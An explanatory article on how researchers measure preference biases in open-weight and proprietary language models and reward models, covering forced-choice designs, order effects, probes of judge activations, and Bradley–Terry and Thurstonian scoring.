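# Preference biases in open-weight and proprietary language models, and how to measure them

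## What a preference bias is and how the two kinds of model differ

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. It has a preference bias if it consistently favors some kinds of options over others when asked to choose. Developers use language models to grade the answers of other models, and people ask them which product to buy or which plan to follow, so these biases can affect both what later models learn and what people read.

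Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten reward models, which developers train to score how good a response is. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "Love" highest, while one that the same developer built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. The two gave different answers even though the developer trained both on the same preference data, according to Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. However, four of the six Llama-based models in the set also scored "Love" highest, so this difference does not hold across the two families.

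A preference here is a stable pattern of choice. A model prefers A to B if it picks A more often when asked repeatedly, and still does so after changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the options. The second condition is needed because a model that almost always answers "the first one" favours a position and may have no preference between the options themselves. This definition doesn't depend on inner experience, so it applies to a reward model, which outputs a single number, as well as to a chatbot.

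### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean a departure from indifference or a departure from what people choose. Suppose two answers differ only in that one uses bullet points, and a model picks the bulleted one nine times in ten. The model is biased towards bullets under the first definition, but not under the second if people also pick the bulleted answer nine times in ten.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences of reward models and people on the same pairs of answers. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as list formatting or technical jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of being rewritten by GPT-4o. Four open-weight reward models scored both rewrites, and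 three annotators per pair chose the one they preferred by majority vote.

For each pair *i*, let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher and 0 otherwise, and let *h*ᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over *N* pairs this gives three quantities:

- the model's rate, (1/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢ, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call skew;
- the human rate, (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ, which serves as the human baseline;
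- the disagreement, (1/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|, which they call miscalibration.

The model's rate minus the human rate is the excess preference.

The reward models picked the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, and people picked it at the same rate, so the models were far from indifferent but their excess preference was zero. The reward models picked the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to indifference, while people picked it in only 20.9%, so the excess preference was 26.6 percentage points. A model can therefore have either bias without the other. With about a hundred pairs per feature, each human rate has a margin of error of up to ten points either way, which is too small to explain the jargon gap.

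For list formatting, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, since annotators would be unlikely to have favoured one version so heavily if the two had looked alike.

Reward models and people can also favour a feature at the same overall rate but disagree on individual pairs. On list formatting, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 12.6% of pairs. Because the overall rates match, those disagreements must split evenly, so the reward models picked the list where people did not in about 6% of pairs, and the reverse happened in another 6%. For jargon, the disagreement exceeded 50%. Two unrelated sets of choices, one at 47.5% and one at 20.9%, would disagree on about 48% of pairs, so a reward model's pick on a jargon pair was almost no help in predicting what people would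 pick. A rate near one half also doesn't show how strongly a model favours one answer in any single pair.

Indifference is the natural standard when the options differ only in something irrelevant, and the human rate is the natural standard when a model stands in for human raters. Human choices are not a standard of correctness, though, and they always come from a particular group. For example, the annotators for list formatting and jargon were paid online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

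### What the choices are about

Much of the research covers **texts that a model judges**, as in the pairs above, where the model picks the better of two responses. Other studies cover **options that a model recommends or compares**, such as two countries, companies or job candidates. A third group covers **outcomes in the world**, for example by having a model choose between saving ten people in one country and fifteen in another.

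A bias in one of these does not necessarily extend to the others, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. The Gemma-based reward model scored a one-word text, and interpreting its ranking as a view about what matters most in life requires separate evidence.

### Tokens, training and reward models

A **token** is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, called the **token probability**. Software then uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a question asks for "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens measure the choice before the model has produced any text.

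**Pretraining** adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. **Post-training** is all later training. It usually includes training on example instructions and answers, then on preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person or another model preferred.

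A **reward model** turns such records into a score. It takes a query *Q* and a response *R* and outputs a number *s*. Its training commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second at

P(*R*₁ preferred to *R*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)).

Under the formula, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. In the opening example, the Llama-based reward model gave "freedom" 3.359 and "LOVE" 3.250, a lead that corresponds to roughly 53% against 47%. An option can therefore rank first even when the preference for it is very slight.

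Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data, so a reward model may be described as Gemma-based or Llama-based. They then use its scores to train another language model, rewarding the responses that score well. A **judge** also evaluates responses, but it is a language model that reads two of them and names the better one in words. The order of the responses can affect a judge's choice when it reads both in one prompt, but it can't affect a reward model's scores, because a reward model scores each response separately.

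### Open-weight, fully open and proprietary models

An **open-weight model** is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run. Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. A **fully open model** also comes with its training data and training recipe; Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are the usual examples. A **proprietary model**, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Some companies offer both open-weight and proprietary models.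 Google, for example, publishes Gemma's weights but not Gemini's.

Research on auditing classifies these differences by what an auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer) and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and methods. Downloading an open-weight model gives white-box access, and a fully open model adds much of the outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access slightly differently, including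 the training procedure but typically not the training data.

Researchers who study preference biases ask what a given measurement detects, which models differ, and why. Each question generally requires more access to the models than the one before it.

| What a researcher wants | Proprietary service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers to a question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
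| Token probabilities | Some services, and only for some tokens | Yes, for every token | Yes, for every token |
| Control over system prompt and filters | Partial; the provider may add its own | Yes, when self-hosted | Yes, when self-hosted |
| A version that stays fixed | No guarantee | Yes, with a stored copy | Yes, with a stored copy |
| Choices of the base model before post-training | Rarely | Where the developer publishes it | Usually |
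| Internal states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining to test a cause | Not with query access alone | Yes | Yes |
| Training text and intermediate checkpoints | No | Usually not | Yes |

The row on token probabilities is the most directly relevant to measurement. With open weights, one run of the model gives the exact probability of each option. A researcher who has only sampled text must repeat the question and count the answers, and a hundred repetitions of an evenly balanced choice still leave a margin of about ten points either way. Rare answers are even harder to measure, because an option with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from a hundred samples about nine times in ten.

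Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the difference between open-weight and proprietary models with a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. Open weights let a researcher check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most likely word, while text output shows only the word the model generates. Asking the model to state its own probabilities doesn't solve this, because the stated figures may not match the ones it computes. Some proprietary services return probabilities for the text they generate, but as of March 2026 Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current service that returned them for tokens the researcher chooses.

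It is also harder to know what a test of a proprietary service measures. The provider may place a hidden system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's question, filter the output, or sample tokens by a method it does not disclose. If a chatbot declines to favour either of two countries, the cause could be the model's parameters, an instruction to stay neutral or a filter, and a researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone. The service may also change. Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers do not always announce updates, and that the two versions of GPT-3.5 compared in an earlier study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that work. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model themselves and recording the settings. Some hosting services preserve much of this advantage by naming the exact model and returning probabilities.

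Finding the cause of a bias takes the most access to a model. To find out what caused the difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, Christian and colleagues read token probabilities from the two language models before and after instruction training, then trained their own reward models from each under identical settings. None of these steps is possible with query access alone. Linking a preference to particular training texts also requires the texts themselves, which are not public for most open-weight models.

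Proprietary models are still useful to study. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing because it shows how a system would behave in use, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally look at the products available to them. A single well-documented result is also enough to prove that a product had a bias on a particular date. But black-box results are hard to generalise. Casper and colleagues warn that they depend on the inputs the evaluator happens to try, and that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

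Because the two kinds of model offer different access, a study may read exact probabilities from open-weight models but count sampled answers from proprietary ones. Part of any gap it finds may then come from the difference in measurement method. It is safer to ask both kinds of model the same question, count sampled answers from both, and report the version and date.

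## Getting a choice out of a model

To measure a preference bias, a researcher has to turn a model's text or probabilities into a record of choices. A complete method for doing this is called an **instrument**, and it consists of the question format, the answer format and the rule for turning answers into numbers. The most common instrument is the **forced choice**, in which the model is given two options and told to pick exactly one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used it to test which numbers, baby names and fictional cities five models preferred. None of these questions has a right answer, which makes the study a simple example of the procedure.

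### A forced choice, step by step

The researcher first chooses the items. Blumer and colleagues sampled 200 numbers between 0 and 999 and took the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names from the 2020 US census. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a list of 200 fictional cities, one of which was a duplicate. They kept the items short because the length, spelling and sound of a name are easy to measure, while two long texts differ in many ways at once.

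The next step is to pair the items. *N* items form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 items form 19,900. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used only 50 items per task and compared all 1,225 pairs, which is enough to rank individual items. Blumer and colleagues instead arranged their 200 items in a circle in random order and paired each one with its two neighbours, which produced 200 pairs, about 1% of the total. Each name appears in only two pairs, too few to reveal much about it, but the full set can show whether names that start with a vowel tend to win.

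Any single wording of a question may skew the answers, so Blumer and colleagues used a language model to produce 50 versions of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Each prompt contained one of these questions, the two names in brackets, and an instruction to reply with only the chosen name. The wording also determines what being chosen means. In a task about a runaway car, Chawla and colleagues asked which of two people should be sacrificed, so the people the model chose most often were the ones it protected least.

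Each pair then appears in both orders, which is called **counterbalancing**. If the options have letters, the researcher should vary those too, because a model may favour the letter A as well as the first position. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tested two ways of assigning letters to answers, and converted the results back to the underlying answers before pooling them. Chawla and colleagues gave the options random identifiers. Blumer and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model repeat the name itself.

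The researcher can now sample answers repeatedly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used ten trials in each order for every comparison. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) collected 40 answers per question, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points when a model is evenly split (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08). Blumer and colleagues asked about each pair once in each order and wording, so their repetition came from the 50 wordings. With 200 pairs and two orders, that makes 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 comparisons for each model and domain.

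Sampled answers also depend on the **temperature**, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At 1, the software picks tokens at the rates the model computes, and lower values favour the most probable token more heavily. Blumer and colleagues used a temperature of 1, then tried 0.7 and 0.1 on three of the models. No preference rate changed by more than about five points.

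With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the token probabilities instead. The model first gives every token a raw score, or **logit**, and a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit. The log-odds of answering A rather than B are therefore the difference between two logits:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = logit(A) − logit(B).

Dang, Kieu and Masud scored 600 forced-choice scenarios from these logits in three open models, according to a comparison of instruments in *GYROval* (2026).

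This method can mislead if the two letters account for little of the total probability. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 3%, B 1%, and the word "I" most of the rest, as the start of "I can't choose". Looking only at the two letters suggests a 75% preference for A, even though the model would almost always refuse. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and the probability of a letter before that reasoning may not match the final choice.

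If the researcher samples text, a program must extract the choice from each reply. The program could count a refusal that begins "A single letter would oversimplify this" as a vote for A. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) sorted more than 11,000 replies into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed replies and errors. It separately flagged replies that hit the length limit, because a reply can be cut off and still contain a usable answer. These categories matter because refusal rates differ between models and between question formats, so a researcher who drops refusals without reporting them may end up comparing models on different questions.

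An evaluation should also record ties separately. A model may respond that two options are equally good, or that it is picking at random, as Chawla and colleagues observed in difficult ethical cases. These replies are not malformed, and they are not quite equivalent to choosing each option half the time.

### Combining the two orders

Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The simplest summary is the average, (90% + 40%)/2 = 65%, which is how often the model would pick A if the order were random.

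Another method averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability:

- A first: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197
- A second: ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405
- average: 0.896
- as a probability: 1 / (1 + e^−0.896) ≈ 71%

The two results differ because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A rate of 90% is 2.2 units from an even split, while a rate of 40% is only 0.4 units away, so the more one-sided rate moves the log-odds average more. The two averages agree when the rates are equally far from 50% in opposite directions, such as 90% and 10%.

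The log-odds average estimates the model's preference without the effect of order, assuming that being first multiplies an option's odds by a fixed factor and being second divides them by the same factor. In the example, the odds of choosing A are 9 when it comes first and 2/3 when it comes second. The average corresponds to odds of √(9 × 2/3) ≈ 2.45, which the order multiplies or divides by about 3.67. If this assumption holds, the model would choose A about 71% of the time if order had no effect.

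Some researchers instead discard pairs on which the model contradicts itself. If they take one answer in each order, the model picks A both times with probability 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and B both times with probability 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. They discard the other 58% of cases, and A's share of the rest is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. This method exaggerates the preference because it multiplies the two odds together (9 × 2/3 = 6) without taking the square root. Even with no order effect, a model that picks A 70% of the time in both orders would seem to pick it 84% of the time. If researchers compare the majority answer in each order, A wins one and B the other, so they discard the pair entirely.

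The average probability better describes what users will see, while the average log-odds better estimates the preference between the options. With sampled answers, the log-odds are infinite if a model picks the same option in every trial, so the researcher needs a correction, such as adding half an answer to each option's count. Exact token probabilities rarely have this problem.

Averaging over both option orders can't reveal a preference when a model ignores the options. Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values. On one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials in each order. Because B stood for opposite choices in the two orders, the average was exactly 50%, the same result an indifferent model would give. Won and colleagues call this behavior **position lock**.

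Won and colleagues checked whether models were locked onto a letter by counting the dilemmas on which a model's majority letter was the same in both orders of the options. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line tool, 39% through the API, and 22% through the API with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason, and on 22% with reasoning enabled. These results should be compared with the roughly 34% of the time that an indifferent model would give the same majority letter by chance. Won and colleagues claim that locked answers don't measure values at all, but they don't claim that the answers given with reasoning are the models' true values. They recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any average.

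### What models prefer among numbers, names and cities

Blumer and colleagues tested four proprietary models and the open-weight Qwen 3.5 35B, choosing mostly small models to keep costs down. They defined 29 features, such as whether a number is prime or a name starts with a vowel, and calculated how often an option with the feature beat one without it. For example, a rate of 0.76 for the vowel feature means that a name starting with a vowel wins 76% of the time against one that doesn't. The study had no human baseline, so it measured bias relative to indifference, and people might well share some of these biases.

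| Option | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Prime number | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Name starting with a vowel | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
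| Number shown first | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Name shown first | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| City shown first | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.39 | No result |

All five models favoured larger numbers and names that were popular in 2020. Four clearly favoured names starting with a vowel. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose them at a rate of 0.60, which could be chance, since only about 60 pairs differed on this feature and Blumer and colleagues corrected for 183 tests. Models also tended to favour names and cities with soft, rounded sounds, like the "bouba" of the title, over those with sharp sounds, like "kiki", though not every model did so reliably. They usually chose shorter city names over longer ones.

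These features overlap. A name like Olivia starts with a vowel, contains several more and has been popular recently, so its wins could come from any of the three. To separate them, Blumer and colleagues fitted a regression with all the features, then built new pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. Recent popularity still raised a name's chance of winning 25 to 36 points above an even split.

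In the new pairs, multiples of ten won 31 to 35 percentage points more often than an even split, whereas in the main data they had won only 37% to 52% of the time. The main data may have masked a preference for round numbers, because multiples of ten are never prime and tend to have small digit sums, and models disfavoured both traits. The conflict is still a reason to be careful with any feature that Blumer and colleagues measured only in the main data.

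The order effect varied much more between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen. The other three proprietary models did so 51% or 52% of the time, so Haiku's result isn't evidence of a general difference between proprietary and open-weight models. The effect also depended on what the models were choosing between. Haiku showed almost no order effect on cities, while GPT-5 Mini had no clear order effect on names but picked the city listed second 61% of the time.

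A strong order effect also limits how large other preferences can appear. If a model picks the first option 82% of the time, it must choose a given option, on average, 64 percentage points more often when that option comes first than when it comes second. Even if the model always chooses the option when it comes first, it then chooses it only 36% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 68%. This is the highest rate possible for any feature that applies to every pair. Haiku's 65% for recently popular names is close to this ceiling, so its preference may be as strong as the other models' even though its rate is lower.

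The prompt's wording also affected the results by more than chance in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and domain, and it accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variation in win rates. Commands such as "Please indicate which…" tended to increase the preference for the first option. When Blumer and colleagues asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet, presumably because it treated the question as a sorting task.

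That wording also gave consistent answers. In an earlier dataset that covered every pair of numbers, only 0.2% of the answers to it conflicted with a single ranking, compared with a third of the answers to "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" A researcher who chose the wording with the most consistent answers would therefore have measured number order, which is probably not the preference they wanted.

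### Other question formats

A forced choice shows which of two options a model picks, but it takes many comparisons to rank a long list or find out how much a model would give up for something. Researchers can ask for this information more directly with other formats.

| Format | What the model receives | What it returns | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two options | One option | How often each option wins |
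| Open ranked list | A category and a criterion, with no options | Several options in order | Which options appear, and where |
| Ramp | A reward whose cost rises from one prompt to the next | A decision to take or decline it | The cost at which the model switches |
| Stated exchange rate | Two goods or outcomes | A number | The logarithm of that number |

An **open ranked list**, such as "name the five best countries to retire in", produces a ranking from one reply and is close to how people use chatbots. But a country can be missing either because the model ranked it sixth or because it never came up. The researcher also can't swap the order of the options, because the model supplies them.

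The order of a list may also reflect how the model writes lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced its fictional cities in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When the same model later compared the cities, the one it had listed earlier won only 44% of the time, not clearly different from chance. This shows that a model's first suggestion need not be its favourite. It doesn't show that ranked lists are wrong, because the original prompt had not asked for a ranking.

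In a **ramp**, the researcher offers the model points for picking an option and raises a penalty attached to that option until the model stops picking it. Hung estimated the switch point with the Spearman–Kärber method, which averages the midpoints of the intervals in which the switches occur, weighted by the share of switches in each. Suppose a model takes the points in 100%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 0% of trials at penalty levels 1 to 5. Then 20% of the switches fall between levels 1 and 2, 40% between 2 and 3, and 20% in each of the last two intervals. The estimated switch point is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.9.

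A more common approach is to fit a smooth curve, but the curve has no switch point if the model never switches. Hung lost 30% of the scores this way. A ramp also depends on how the researcher describes the cost, since a model may treat "a cost of 7 out of 10" and "a severe cost" differently.

To get a **stated exchange rate**, researchers ask the model directly for the trade-off, such as how many hours of repetitive work are worth one hour of free time. They usually take the logarithm of the rate so that two to one and one to two are equally far from an even trade. This format is quick, but models often give unusable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero to every item Hung could score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 96% of them. A zero might mean that the outcome is worthless or that the model won't trade it at all. If every answer is zero, researchers also can't tell which outcomes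 the model values more.

The four formats produce scores in different units, so a win rate of 0.7 can't be compared directly with a switch point of 2.9. Researchers can standardise the scores and compare how each format ranks the same outcomes.

### Reading more than a judge's final answer

With an open-weight judge, a researcher can also inspect the computation behind the verdict. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates its activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares several ways of reading these activations.

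The simplest method is to read the final logits, which show which answer a judge picks and how strongly it favours that answer. A **logit lens** applies the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, to an earlier layer. This gives the verdict the model would reach if it stopped there. A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations, in this case to predict which answer people preferred.

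Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the answer that looks better on the surface is worse. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. Agreement was similar for the logit lens averaged over all layers, at 46.1%, but a probe trained on the activations reached 84.6%.

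Much of that gain could have come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on this set. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before retraining the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations seem to contain information about which answer people prefer beyond those nine features.

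The probe learned from human labels, so its accuracy shows that the activations can predict human choices. It doesn't show that the judge secretly prefers the better answer, since the judge may not have used that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram make the same distinction. The verdict is still the relevant result for a study of the model's own bias, because it is what a developer who uses the judge will get.

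Editing the activations gives more direct evidence of what affects a verdict. In 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run on a changed input and checked whether the verdict flipped. The swap first flipped verdicts reliably at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, while the final verdict only became readable with the logit lens at about 91%. They also switched off a few attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text. Switching off the heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

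Training a probe isn't always worth the effort. Across eight sets of answer pairs, a simpler probe based on the logit lens beat the order-averaged verdict by seven points on average, but most of the gain came from sets where length predicted the human labels. On two sets where length did not predict them, the probe was slightly worse. It also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe only if length alone predicts at least 75% of the human labels correctly. They took that threshold from the same eight sets, so it may not hold for others.

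## Turning choices into scores

A forced-choice experiment records which pairs of options were compared and how often each option won. An option's win rate depends on which options it was compared with, so win rates alone aren't enough to rank the options. An option that wins 60% of its comparisons with popular options may belong above one that wins 80% against unpopular ones. Researchers therefore fit a score to each option so that the differences between scores predict the choices. When the options are outcomes in the world, researchers usually call these scores **utilities**.

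### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models

Most studies use one of two statistical models, which Thurstone published in 1927 and Bradley and Terry in 1952. Under the **Bradley–Terry model**, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between two scores:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

The gap between two options' scores is the natural log of the odds of choosing one over the other, which is a rearrangement of the formula developers use to train reward models. If a language model picks A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it also picks B over C 80% of the time, A's score is 2.77 higher than C's, so the model should pick A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. Researchers can check such predictions against pairs they left out when fitting the scores.

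The **Thurstonian model** treats an option's utility as something that varies from one choice to the next. Each utility has a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the language model picks whichever option has the higher utility on that occasion. If the two utilities vary independently, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ²(A) + σ²(B). The probability of choosing A is therefore

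P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Φ reaches 80% at *z* ≈ 0.84. With both variances at 1, the denominator is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the gap between the means is 0.84 × 1.41 ≈ 1.19.

The gaps of 1.39 and 1.19 describe the same behaviour in different units. The two models also make similar predictions. Two Thurstonian gaps of 1.19 would put A ahead of C about 95% of the time, compared with 94% under Bradley–Terry. The choice of variances matters more. Raising both variances from 1 to 4 would double the gap required for the same 80%, to 2.38. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every variance at 1, while *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate variance for each option. Separate variances can describe an outcome whose interpretation by a language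 model varies each time, but they double the number of quantities to estimate from the same choices.

Software starts with guessed scores, predicts how often each option should win, and adjusts the scores until the predictions match the observed rates as closely as possible. Adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researcher has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average score to 0. An option that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, like the log-odds of a completely one-sided pair, unless the researcher penalises extreme scores.

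The scores also need error margins. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts, in five rounds that gave each concept five partners. It then randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and refitted the scores each time. The spread of the results shows how much a finding depends on which comparisons were included. Every language model had the same resamples, so chance differences in resampling could not favour one model over another.

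### Estimating what each feature adds

Researchers often want to know about features, such as length, more than about individual items. **Feature regression** replaces each option's score with a weighted sum of its features:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(*x*₁(A) − *x*₁(B)) + β₂(*x*₂(A) − *x*₂(B)) + …

Here *x*₁(A) might be 1 if answer A has bullet points and 0 if it doesn't. A weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so a bulleted answer would beat an otherwise identical plain one about 62% of the time. The researcher can also include a weight for being shown first, to separate the effect of order from the other effects.

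The regression is useful because features tend to occur together. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, chooses at random when they are equally long, and ignores bullet points. Bulleted answers are often longer, so 100 pairs of one bulleted and one plain answer might look like this:

| Longer answer | Pairs | Wins for the bulleted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted | 70 | 56 |
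| Neither | 20 | 10 |
| Plain | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

The bulleted answer wins 68% of the time even though bullets have no effect. The regression doesn't attribute these wins to bullets because it uses the differences between the rows. Win rates of 80%, 50% and 20% correspond to log-odds of 1.39, 0 and −1.39, and only weights of 1.39 for length and 0 for bullets reproduce them.

The features of real texts are harder to separate. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven language models wrote essays with and without an added appeal to do their best. With the appeal, the essays were about 17 words longer and used more rare words, and a separate language model rated their arguments as deeper and more coherent. A panel of judges picked them 84% of the time, and each of these features was associated with winning. A raw win rate for longer essays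 would therefore attribute some of the effect of better arguments to length. A regression can separate these effects only if the data include enough long essays with weak arguments and short ones with strong arguments. It also can't correct for a feature that nobody measured.

Survey researchers use **conjoint experiments** to study how people choose between candidates or products. These experiments prevent the problem by setting every attribute at random. Their usual measure is the **average marginal component effect**, which is the average change in an option's probability of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others still vary at random.

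Suppose the judge from the example compares answers that are each long or short, and bulleted or plain, with equal probability. A long answer wins 50% of its pairs with other long answers and 80% of its pairs with short ones. Each kind of pair occurs half the time, so its overall win rate is 65%. A short answer wins 50% of its pairs with other short answers and 20% of its pairs with long ones, or 35% overall. The effect of length is 65 − 35 = 30 percentage points, and the effect of bullets is zero. Because the attributes are assigned at random, subtracting one win rate from the other gives the correct effect without a regression.

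This effect depends on the mix of options in the experiment. Suppose the judge always picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise follows the same rule about length. If half of all answers are correct, then in half of the pairs both answers are right or both are wrong. Length can affect only those pairs, so its effect falls to 15 points. If 90% of answers are correct, length can affect 82% of pairs, and its effect is about 25 points. Two studies of the same language model can therefore report different effects without either being wrong.

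### A common scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the first version of *Utility Engineering* in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact. Each prompt showed two of them as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with only A or B.

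They report results for 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, although their appendix lists 28 open-weight models as the set for most experiments:

| Access | Models in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Open-weight | Nine Llama models (versions 2 to 3.3), fourteen Qwen models (1.5 and 2.5), three Gemma 2 models, two OLMo 2 models |
| Proprietary | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 |

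All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe systems that developers have since replaced.

Comparing every pair of 500 outcomes would take 124,750 comparisons. By default, Mazeika and colleagues used 2*N* log₂ *N* pairs for *N* outcomes, which is about 8,970 here, or 7% of the total. They began with a random set in which every outcome had the same number of partners, then fitted the Thurstonian model. They next selected pairs with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons, asked the language model about those, and refitted. Comparisons between outcomes with similar utilities are more informative than those where the preference is already clear. The resulting Thurstonian model predicted choices more accurately than one fitted to the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

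Mazeika and colleagues sampled 20 answers per pair at a temperature of 1, ten in each order, and averaged the two orders. They argue that a model which always answers "A" on a pair is expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the orders also improved the fit across many models. These results support their explanation for closely matched options, but they don't show that indifference causes every fixed answer.

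The fitted utilities were tested on pairs that the fit had not used. In 92.0% of these pairs, GPT-4o more often chose the outcome with the higher utility. For utilities fitted to a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%. GPT-4o also chose its favoured outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time on average. The random program averaged 58.7%, which is above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

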